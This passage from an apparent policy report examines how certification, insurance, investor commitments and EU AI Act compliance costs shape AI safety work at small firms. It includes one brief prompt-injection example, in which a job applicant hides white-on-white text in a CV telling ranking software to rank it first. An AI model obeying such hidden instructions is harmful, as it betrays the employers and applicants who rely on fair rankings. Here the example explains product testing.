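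The certificate doesn't show that a product is safe. The auditor might confirm that the firm follows its procedure for testing its rankings, without discovering that the test misses discrimination against older applicants. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* makes a similar point about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence: an ISO 42001 audit can't show how an agent behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave.

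AIUC launched its own certificate, AIUC-1, in 2025 to fill this gap. It includes tests of the product itself, such as its resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI reads. A job applicant, for example, might add white text on a white background to a CV that tells the software to rank that CV first. The table draws on the security specialist Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

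| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | how the organisation manages AI | more than 50 controls for a particular AI agent |
| Who approves the auditors | independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Tests of the product | none required from the auditor | AIUC tests it, and retests every quarter |
| What a pass leaves open | whether the product behaves safely | products, versions and uses outside the audit |

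AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. The hiring-software firm could get an assistant that schedules interviews certified and leave out the tool that ranks applicants. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model version and data the audit covered.

Zeltser also worries about conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor chooses the auditor, who wants to be hired again. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses.

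That reply works only for losses that AIUC insures. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that AIUC's first policy, for the voice company ElevenLabs, covers data leaks and financial loss from an AI agent's false statements. Under a policy like this, AIUC would lose little money if its tests missed discrimination against job applicants.

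Small firms are not prominent among the early customers. AI Era's *AIUC-1* names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as certified. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* puts ElevenLabs' value at $11 billion and says that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Kvist hopes that AIUC-1 will do for AI startups what SOC 2, a widely used security report, did for software startups that wanted large customers. The certification of three companies like these is weak evidence that firms with 12 people will follow.

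### Insurers' conditions and exclusions

The retailer may also want the firm to carry liability insurance. An insurer can then ask how the firm tests its product, and charge more or refuse cover if the answers are poor. AIUC uses its audit results to set prices, so a firm that fixes faults could pay less.

Ordinary business insurance is mostly moving towards excluding AI. The law firm Fenwick says that older policies often covered AI losses without mentioning them, and that insurers now prefer to state what they cover or, more often, what they don't. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury linked to generative AI.

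The definition is broad, covering any trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The ranking tool would probably count because it runs on a language model. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical five-person marketing shop that faces a trademark claim over AI-written advertising, after which the owner learns that the insurer added an exclusion at the last renewal.

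Nobody seems to know how common these exclusions are. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, couldn't say in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve them. Carrier Management (2026) expected it to stay unclear how widely insurers used them, at least until policies came up for renewal.

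An exclusion does little for safety by itself, because a firm that tests its product loses the same cover as one that doesn't. It could help if it drove firms to buy separate AI insurance with safety conditions. But Jones Day (2026) points out that other policies, including cyber insurance and technology errors-and-omissions insurance (which covers faulty software and professional mistakes), may still pay for some AI losses. If bad rankings cost the retailer money, the hiring-software firm would probably claim under an errors-and-omissions policy, so it might not notice the new exclusion.

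Premium discounts are also a weak incentive for a firm this small. Suppose its insurance costs €10,000 a year and an audited product gets 30 percent off. The firm would save €3,000 a year, which doesn't justify a €30,000 audit. But if the retailer refuses to sign without insurance and the insurer refuses to cover an untested product, the firm stands to lose €67,000 a year.

### Investors and the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

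Investors can intervene earlier than customers, before a firm has a product to sell. The best-known attempt came from Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture capital firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe. In *Responsible AI Coalition*, its 2023 plan for the project, RIL argued that none of the many AI initiatives under way focused enough on startups or had enough startups following it.

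RIL launched its voluntary commitments in San Francisco in November 2023, alongside US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Axios reported that 35 investors signed, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Bain Capital and Mayfield. They promised to secure support for responsible AI within companies, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products, and keep improving. RIL also published a guide to carrying out these commitments at a startup.

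The Commerce Department gave feedback on the commitments but didn't make them binding. A senior official told Axios that they could be a "bridge to regulation" (*VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, 2023). The investors' argument was commercial. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said people would adopt AI widely only if they felt comfortable with it. RIL's adviser Lauren Wagner told Fortune (2023) that startups need customers to trust their systems.

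The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that more than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations had signed by early 2024. The law firm told startups to expect these investors to ask for risk forecasts, detailed testing plans, evidence of internal oversight and adversarial testing. The hiring-software firm might have had to show such investors its bias tests before receiving any money.

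Other investors objected. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reports that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the pledge with "Absolutely not". Some opponents saw safety debates as a form of censorship and a drag on technology. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* relayed a joke that the signatories were a list of investors to avoid, and itself complained of vague definitions and a limiting approach to testing.

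The dispute showed that a founder who disliked the questions could take money from a fund that didn't ask them, and that a fund could sign and then ask nothing without breaking any law.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) still existed in 2025 but had shifted its focus to founders. *EDGES by RIL*, its invitation to a gathering for technology leaders, advertises sessions on risk and difficult decisions but doesn't mention the commitments. The Startups and Society Initiative, which merged into RIL, describes its work as coaching, practical frameworks and community. The Ford Foundation gave RIL $500,000 in general support for March 2025 to December 2026.

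Some of the same questions have since entered investment contracts. Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026) compares the model contracts of the American and British venture capital associations. Both contracts now contain warranties about AI. A warranty is a promise that a fact about the company is true, and the company may have to pay if it isn't. The American warranties mainly cover whether the company has used generative AI lawfully and kept its rights to its intellectual property.

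The British text covers all AI and addresses safety much more fully. It includes promises by the company that its systems don't cause harm or produce biased or inaccurate results, and that it has policies and documents to support ethical use. If the hiring-software firm knew that its rankings were skewed, it would have to tell the investor or risk a claim later. But many of the British clauses are negotiable, and one option lets a company promise only that it complies with AI law as far as it is aware. This could reward a firm for not checking whether it complies, although Orrick says awareness extends to what the firm should have known.

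Model contracts are a starting point for lawyers, so they don't show how many deals keep the clauses or how many investors can judge the answers. A survey of 56 venture capital professionals between September 2025 and February 2026 gives some idea of investors' ability to judge them. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73 percent expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially. ImpactAlpha adds that only 14 percent, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and 27 percent thought they had enough expertise.

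The organisations behind the survey promote responsible AI as an investment, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to take part, so investors as a whole may be even less prepared than the respondents. Pressure on investors could grow, since about half of the respondents expected their funds' backers to bring up responsible AI at the next fundraising.

### Whether customer demand changes the work

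The best evidence for market pressure comes from interviews with people who do this work. Deng and colleagues describe two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on making AI decisions explainable gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Such a request is tied to a sale, unlike the general argument that a good reputation will eventually bring in money.

Expected regulation also helps people get resources for safety work, and they often cite it when they ask their managers for a budget. The review found this especially effective in companies with legal and compliance departments. The hiring-software firm has neither, so a question from the retailer may get its attention sooner than a law that takes effect in a year.

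Winning a budget doesn't guarantee useful work. Deng and colleagues warn that arguments based on profit can lead to superficial compliance, and cite companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity. Studies in finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise. The hiring-software firm could likewise run one poor test, tick the box on the retailer's form and make the sale.

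### Harm to people outside the contract

Buyers mostly ask about harm to themselves. The retailer wants to protect its data and fill its vacancies. If the software wrongly rejects 20 of the retailer's 1,000 applicants, those 20 people lose a chance of work, but they have no part in the contract. The retailer can probably fill the jobs from the other applicants and may never notice the errors.

An employer, such as a retailer, that may have to pay for discrimination has a reason to ask about bias and to demand proof. Market pressure then passes a legal duty on to a firm that regulators might never inspect. Without that duty, the employer could easily drop the question about bias from its questionnaire. Certification doesn't fully solve this problem, because Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society.

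No purchasing department vets consumer apps, and someone who downloads a companion chatbot doesn't ask to see its test results. Character.AI still had more than 20 million monthly users after the wrongful-death lawsuit against it, which casts doubt on the idea that people will abandon a product they have reason to distrust.

A model supplier can fill part of this gap. An app maker that pays to use Anthropic's model has to follow Anthropic's guidelines on consumer chatbots and services for minors. But the app maker could download an open-weight model instead, perhaps from the small model lab. The lab could put conditions in its licence, but it couldn't see who broke them or cut off their access. Investors could still object, though a fund that owns shares in 50 startups and expects most to fail may accept the risk for the chance of fast growth.

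### The cost of proof and the power of suppliers

Certificates can impose the same kind of fixed cost that startups dislike in regulation. If the hiring-software firm's customers expected three certificates, each costing €30,000 a year, the firm would spend €90,000 a year, or 4.5 percent of its revenue.

Certificates can also save work. If 30 customers each send a yearly questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer, at €60 an hour, the firm spends €36,000 a year on answers. A €30,000 certificate that replaced them all would pay for itself. With five customers, the answers would cost only €6,000, far less than the certificate. The saving also depends on buyers accepting the certificate in place of the questionnaire. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well, and to check whether an AIUC-1 holder also has ISO 42001. A careful buyer may therefore want two certificates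 and still send questions.

A firm can decline a customer's demands and sell to someone else, an option it doesn't have with a law. It has less choice about its model supplier. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic forbids customers to train other AI models on its model's outputs without permission. The small model lab would have to ask a much larger competitor before using those outputs to improve its own model. The ban has a safety purpose, since it limits distillation, but it also protects Anthropic's business.

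The hiring-software firm would face a similar conflict if its supplier launched a recruitment tool. It would then depend on a competitor that could withdraw its most important component without notice. The firm could keep a second supplier ready or move to an open-weight model, although it would have to retest its rankings after switching. A careless firm could also switch to avoid a strict supplier. A rule that suppliers must give notice and reasons before ending access for minor breaches would protect the firm and still let suppliers stop dangerous use at once.

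## What safety work costs a small team

Startup associations usually count safety work as hours and fees that a firm would not otherwise spend, and that take a larger share of revenue at a small firm. Others see much of it as good engineering described in legal terms, because a competent team already tests its product, keeps records and fixes what customers complain about. The two sides can disagree about how much the same week of work adds to a firm's costs, because that depends on what the firm would have done anyway.

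Most of the evidence comes from interviews, or from estimates that people made before anyone had to comply. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) instead records what one small company did and how long some of it took.

### Inside a startup

The company sells AI software that helps industrial firms train and support their workers. It has about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products is a high-risk system under the AI Act, but its management decided to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers was its AI governance officer, and Papakyriakopoulos supervised the research from outside the company.

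They identified 14 requirements that concern developers, such as logging, human oversight and technical documentation, directly from the legal text. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met to discuss them. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, the most time management thought it could spare, and Jarvers fitted it into an already scheduled two-day planning session. The staff split into small groups and wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what more it could do. The whole team then charted the 14 resulting strategies by likely impact and effort.

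Some of the requirements served goals the developers already had, some were ones the company already met, and some looked to the developers like paperwork for somebody else. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed one requirement of each kind for eight weeks.

| Requirement | First step | Staff time | What the developers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | installed Langfuse, a free tool that records each step an AI system takes | about 32 hours | a way to trace faults that customers report |
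| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | checked the chatbot and wrote down the result | about 2 hours | nothing new, since the chatbot already did this |
| Technical documentation | drew diagrams of how the software fits together | about 8 hours | "negligible" value beyond compliance |

The logging tool best supports the good-engineering view. The developers wanted it for debugging, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and it also met most of a legal duty to record events. But when two developers ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because an important delivery was due. For certain high-risk systems, the law also requires a record of which person checked a result, but the company's logs identify only the customer organisation.

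The developers rated technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as high effort and low impact. They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and they thought a formal process would mainly help auditors. Data governance confused them because they build on other companies' models and don't train their own. The hiring-software firm would face the same problem.

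Delays by the authorities added to the burden. Twenty months after lawmakers passed the AI Act, the simplified documentation form it provides for small firms was still not available. The company could write a full file and perhaps have to redo it, or wait for the form and risk being late.

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. One participant wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". These answers are compatible, since governance work can improve a product and still delay other work that would improve it more.

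The meeting took 12 staff hours, bringing the recorded total to 54. Those hours cover only first steps on three of the 14 requirements. They exclude the time Jarvers spent reading the law and preparing, so the actual total was higher.

A typical startup would probably find the work harder. This company already held certificates for information security and AI management, so it had procedures that others would have to write. Its staff answered questionnaires that asked for their names and came from a colleague whose job was to make governance succeed. The work also had no legal deadline. The recorded hours are still better evidence than a forecast, but they come from one firm.

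### Low priority and little time

Interviews at many other companies suggest that safety work normally competes with other work for time. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. People who did the work described understaffed teams, budgets that other departments controlled, and burnout from taking on tasks outside their jobs.

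The finding that startups struggle more than large companies to win support for such work rests on only six of the studies. One of these, by Crockett and colleagues in 2021, found that people in small businesses and startups understood why they should check their models for bias but had little capacity to do it. Counting the studies that mention a problem also doesn't measure how many hours it takes up.

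With funding from Google, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, who decide what a software team builds next, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They divided eight practices into two groups. Low-resource practices are ones a person can start alone, such as protecting private data or asking what a model's limits are. High-resource practices, such as bias testing and audits, need money, training or approval from above.

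Among the respondents, 47 percent had taken steps to protect data privacy and 38 percent had asked about a model's data or limitations. Only 30 percent had tested for bias, 25 percent had audited a tool and 14 percent had done adversarial testing. A fifth had done none of the eight practices. Uptake didn't divide neatly by the resources required, because ethics training counts as high-resource and was the second most common practice. Some respondents used AI tools at work but didn't develop them, so they would have had little reason to attack a model on purpose.

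Lack of resources or tools was a problem for 46 percent of respondents, but 77 percent said it was unclear what responsible use meant, which money alone would not fix. Respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 43 percent of those with one did, or roughly nine times the share. Companies that already test their models may also be more likely to write policies, so a policy might not cause much testing by itself.

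Smith and colleagues controlled for company size but gave no separate results for small firms. Their interviews suggest an advantage for small teams. Product managers at large companies often assumed that another department was handling responsible AI, an assumption nobody in a firm of 12 can make. The founder can also approve a test without going through several layers of management, though the firm still needs an engineer with time to run it.

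### Where the money figures come from

ACT cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for and which estimated the costs before the law was final.

The two cost estimates are very different. The smaller covers five requirements, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy, for an imaginary product that costs €170,000 to develop. It is based on a list of tasks that would take 343 hours of staff time a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. An additional employee working one-fifth time, security testing and some extra data bring the total to €29,277 a year, about 17 percent of the development cost.

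Experts at a workshop told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. At €60 an hour, the same work would cost about €50,000. The estimate also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom a firm without its own lawyer is more likely to need.

Renda and colleagues recognised that companies would do some of this work anyway, so they applied a discount. They assumed existing practice could cover at most half the cost, and gave each industry a share of that discount according to how much it relied on data. By 2025 the average discount came to 36 percent, which cut the yearly cost to €18,629. The researchers had to assume how much of the work companies were already doing, which the two sides dispute, because nobody had measured it.

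Setting up a quality management system and getting a first product through assessment would cost more, between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. These figures came from interviews with one health software expert at Philips, who described a 100-person company launching a medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop found his estimates the most realistic.

To adjust for smaller firms, Renda and colleagues treated about half of most set-up costs as fixed and let the rest vary with staff numbers. By this formula, a firm of 50 would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, and a firm of 12 would pay €179,000 to €256,000. The hiring-software firm would not need the outside audits, because providers of recruitment tools assess themselves, so its cost would fall to between €132,000 and €188,000. That includes a €62,400 salary for a full-time employee to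 look after the system, whom a team of 12 is unlikely to hire.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said their impact assessment left out the cost of a quality system because most companies making AI already had one, and that including it would be "misleading". Leaving it out is reasonable for an established maker of medical devices, but much less so for a young software company that has never sold a regulated product.

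### How the figures travelled

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reused these estimates in *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*. Its press release, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a typical small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

The €31 billion can be reconstructed from Renda and colleagues' higher forecast, which put European investment in AI at about €182 billion between 2021 and 2025. Seventeen percent of that is €31 billion. But the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that do none of the required work already. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the research institute where Renda's team was based, objected that the €31 billion estimate did not account for either limit. If a tenth of systems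 are counted as high-risk and the cost is reduced for work companies already do, the tables in Renda and colleagues' study give about €2.4 billion for the same five years.

CEPS also called the €400,000 figure too high, and suggested that the think tank had added €330,000 and €71,400 together. The think tank has a better defence here, because the original study gives €401,450 as the top of its first-year range for a company of 100 people with no quality system. The think tank's mistake was to present the worst case for a fairly large SME as what a typical SME could expect.

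Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that €400,000 would use up 40 percent of a typical European SME's yearly profit, assuming sales of €10 million and a 10 percent profit margin. But €10 million is the upper limit for a small enterprise, and more than nine in ten EU companies are micro enterprises, with far lower sales. With a more realistic turnover and the same margin, the hiring-software firm would earn €200,000 a year, half of what it would have to spend.

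These numbers were still in use in March 2026. Writing for the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) claimed in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a company of 50 making AI for regulated products could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year, and lose up to 40 percent of its profits. The lower figure is Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for a firm of that size. A footnote breaks the higher figure into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. At least half of this "initial" cost recurs every year, and the €150,000 a year seems to count some of it again.

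### Newer and alternative estimates

The figures in that footnote come from a 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, the researchers interviewed 23 AI providers, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. These interviews are more recent than the Philips expert's estimate and cover more companies, but the providers were predicting their costs because the technical standards were unfinished. Mistral's costs are also a poor guide to those of a 12-person firm.

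Cost estimates depend heavily on the method. The consultancy Intellera (2022) considered four scenarios and estimated that a small or medium-sized AI provider would need between 2.02 and 70.6 full-time staff. The cost ranged from €229,444 to about €4 million, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Act help or hindrance SMEs*. The cheapest scenario assumed that publicly supported innovation hubs and testing centres would share some of the work. Even then, the two full-time employees would make up a sixth of the hiring-software firm's staff.

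The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost developers of general-purpose models between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital cost of building a model. The estimate used an early draft of the rules and assumed, among other things, that five people would work on compliance full-time for three months. Those 15 person-months would take about 3 percent of the small model lab's yearly staff time. At $10,000 a month, they would cost $150,000, or roughly 8 percent of the $1.8 million in computing that a training run like Arcee's would need at $2 per chip-hour. The lab's actual duties are lighter than those in the draft, but a percentage calculated for expensive models can't simply be applied to a cheaper one.

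Early surveys of startups are useful as a history of what founders feared, but none of the companies had yet complied with the final AI Act. *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) asked AI startups and venture capital firms about the law while it was still a proposal. For DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), researchers interviewed nine startups and SMEs, all nominees for the association's own award.

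The number of startups affected is also uncertain. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* sorted more than 2,400 uses of AI at 628 German startups into the Act's risk classes, and the institute now asks the EU to revisit the Commission's assumption.

All these estimates leave out products that companies decide not to build. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose machines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety sensors. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. She doesn't name the company, and her association was lobbying to change the law, but a study of compliance spending would record no cost for such a decision. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for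 artificial intelligence governance* similarly criticizes the 2021 study for counting total compliance costs but not effects on the market or any disproportionate effect on SMEs.

### A year's work at the hiring-software firm

The table below illustrates a safety programme for the hiring-software firm, which has 12 staff and €2 million in revenue. It assumes staff time costs €480 a day, or €60 an hour. The last column is a guess at how much of the work a reasonably careful firm would do without any safety norm.

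| Task in the first year | Staff days | Days the firm would spend anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and review them after six months | 4 | 1 |
| Build a bias and accuracy test, then repeat it three times | 16 | 6 |
| Install logging and check the logs | 10 | 8 |
| Write the technical file | 15 | 3 |
| Write instructions for employers | 3 | 2 |
| Handle complaints and incidents | 5 | 4 |
| Hold a workshop and train staff | 3 | 0 |
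| Retest when the supplier changes its model | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **60** | **26** |

Sixty days of work cost €28,800. Another €12,200 would pay for some legal advice, a few days of a shared outside expert and the computing for the tests, bringing the total to €41,000, or about 2 percent of revenue. If the firm would have done 26 days of the work anyway, the extra cost is about €28,500, or 1.4 percent. In this example, the argument about good engineering concerns roughly €12,500 a year, which matters to a small firm, but most of the cost remains whichever side is right.

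The second year would take less work, perhaps 36 staff days, because the test and the technical file would already exist. But the work isn't spread evenly across the team. If only one engineer understands the ranking system well, she might have to do 35 of the first year's 60 staff days herself, about a sixth of her working year. This would hurt the firm more by delaying its product than by adding to its expenses.

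The programme costs far less than the €132,000 to €188,000 that the 2021 formula implies, mainly because it includes no full-time compliance officer and no complete quality system. It would catch many faults in the rankings, but it might not satisfy the AI Act. The 2026 amendments let small firms scale down their quality systems, so the legal minimum may lie between the programme's cost and the formula's estimate. The firm can't know that minimum until the standards and the simplified form are available.

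### What a busy team drops first

When time runs short, people often do a task less thoroughly rather than drop it. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who knew how to examine bias in depth but had time only for surface-level checks. Others worried that documentation had become a box-ticking exercise. Shortages of time and money also limited work with people outside the company, such as users and subject experts.

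Adversarial testing and audits are probably the most vulnerable to being cut, since they were the least common practices in Smith and colleagues' survey and need the most support from managers. This is an inference, because the survey didn't record what people had given up. The developers in the startup workshop would presumably have dropped the technical file first, because they saw the least value in it.

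An outside deadline could reverse that order, because a regulator or customer can easily ask for a missing document but may never notice a missing test. The hiring-software firm might finish its technical file, compare its rankings for men and women once, and skip the comparison by age and the repeat tests. It would then look better prepared than a firm with thorough tests and an unfinished file, although its product could be less safe.

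### Measuring the extra work

Time records could show how much of the cost is extra. Researchers could recruit 100 small firms with high-risk products and 100 similar firms without them, and ask each to log its hours on testing, documentation, monitoring and legal work. The records would have to begin well before 2 December 2027, when the main high-risk duties start, and continue for at least a year afterwards. Subtracting the second group's change in hours from the first group's would give an estimate of the extra work the law caused. That estimate would replace the discount that Renda and colleagues had to assume.

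Hours alone wouldn't show whether the work was useful, so outside testers should run the same checks on each product before and after the duties begin. If firms spent more time on testing and their products made fewer errors, the law would have improved safety somewhat, and governments could calculate how much work that took. If only the hours spent on documents rose and the error rate stayed the same, the startup associations would be right about most of the burden. If neither the hours nor the error rate changed much, that would suggest firms were already doing the work or were ignoring the law, and the researchers would need to inspect some of the files to find out which.

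The study should also follow firms that withdraw or cancel a product, because otherwise it would count only the companies that could afford to stay. It should report results separately for firms with fewer than 10, 10 to 49 and 50 to 249 staff, because an average across all SMEs could hide a cost that a company of 200 can easily pay but a team of 12 can't.

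## Who writes the norms, and how small firms take part

How much work a norm requires depends partly on who drafts it. People who work alongside a large safety department may write rules that only such a department can follow. Small firms help write some AI norms, usually through an association or a single volunteer, but large companies and governments have agreed on others without them.

### Six companies and the White House

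In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

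The accord has four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An internal audit needs someone who didn't build the system, and OpenAI can assign a separate team. If only one engineer at the hiring-software firm understands the ranking system, she would have to audit her own work and report to a board that might be just the two founders.

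The accord doesn't cover that firm. But the White House is considering whether to make it binding, and large customers could copy its terms into their supplier questionnaires. Small firms would then have to imitate a structure that suits companies with thousands of staff.

### How a European AI standard is made

For the hiring-software firm, the most important norms are the European standards for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, set up a committee called JTC 21 to write them. The committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries working on about 35 documents, according to *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), the interview study that supplied some of the recent cost estimates.

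The European Commission first requests a standard. Experts in a working group draft it, and national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN then collect public comments. The national bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission checks it. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law.

A firm takes part by joining the AI committee of its national standards body. The committee agrees the country's position, and the firm can ask to send its own expert to JTC 21. A company with offices in ten countries can do this in each of them. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), one expert describes seeing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

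Much of the text starts in SC 42, a committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than a third of JTC 21's drafts closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. A firm that takes part only in Europe may therefore arrive after others have made the main choices.

Associations of small firms also have weaker rights at the international level than in Europe. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small and medium-sized companies with EU funding, may join any committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It can give a formal opinion on a draft but has no vote. At the international bodies ISO and IEC, it must apply to each committee separately, and some committees have turned it down, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025).

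### Who sits on the committees

No public count breaks down JTC 21's experts by firm size, and the available counts measure different things. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no official statistics on the experts' employers.

| Committee | Who takes part | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, from online profiles | 78 of 143 identified experts came from companies or consultancies | more than half of the experts; firm size |
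| JTC 21, from its own questionnaire | civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half | firm size |
| Britain's national AI committee | more than half from industry, including large multinationals | the size of the other companies |
| Dutch national AI committee | 30 of 52 members from industry | firm size |
| Austrian committees on all subjects | SMEs were 44 percent of the organisations that appoint experts | AI committees; how many experts each organisation sends |

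The two figures for JTC 21 could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies, only 38 percent of its sample, and another 24 from consultancies. If consultants described themselves as "independents" in the questionnaire, that count would not have grouped them with companies. Corporate Europe Observatory also found most of its sample on LinkedIn, where consultants have a commercial reason to advertise committee work, so its sample may overrepresent them.

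The Austrian figure, from CEN and CENELEC's *SMEs play a key role in Austrian standardization*, is the only one that separates companies by size. It counts organisations, not people. If two small firms each sent one expert and a multinational sent five, small firms would make up two-thirds of the organisations but only two-sevenths of the experts.

Few of the 23 AI providers that Kilian and colleagues interviewed took an active part in standards work, and participation was especially low among the smaller ones. Most small and medium-sized providers said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly", because they lacked staff, money and knowledge of the process. Some called the discussions one-sided. The researchers work for a German AI trade association, a testing company and an investor's policy institute, all of which would gain from more help for startups. But the finding fits a comment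 by Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the standards committee JTC 21, who told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can.

### What a seat costs

Participation is free in Luxembourg, according to Tantar (2023), who led the country's AI delegation, but many other national bodies charge for membership. Companies usually also pay their experts' travel costs.

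Staff time costs more than fees or travel. If the hiring-software firm had an engineer spend two days a month attending meetings and reading drafts, her 24 days a year would cost €11,520 at €480 a day. A €3,000 allowance for fees and travel would bring the total to about €14,500 a year, or 0.7 percent of revenue. Those days would take up about a tenth of her working year, on top of the 35 days the firm's safety programme might already require.

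Two days a month may not be enough to have much influence. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that taking part in meetings while gathering her members' views was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents.

Persistent participants can gain influence, though, because few people do most of the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Tantar advised choosing three or four relevant projects and engaging actively in them. She convened the JTC 21 working group on operational aspects despite coming from a small country.

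Newcomers have since had less chance to join the drafting. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of its most delayed drafts. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated arguments among the experts over participation rules and working methods.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The small model lab has more to gain from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders on several drafts. Any interested organisation could ask to contribute, so the easiest way to take part was to send a written comment.

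Model providers also discussed the content with the experts who chaired the drafting, in separate workshops without other stakeholders present. The lab could have qualified as a provider, but the hiring-software firm, which rents its model, could not. Members of the European Parliament later complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes.

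Industry groups called the code too restrictive, and civil society groups thought its drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. The final obligations on small labs were fairly light. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Other providers have chapters on transparency and copyright, and a standard form for documenting their models. The lighter obligations are probably due more to the AI Act, which already reserved the heaviest duties for the most advanced models, than to anything small labs said during the drafting.

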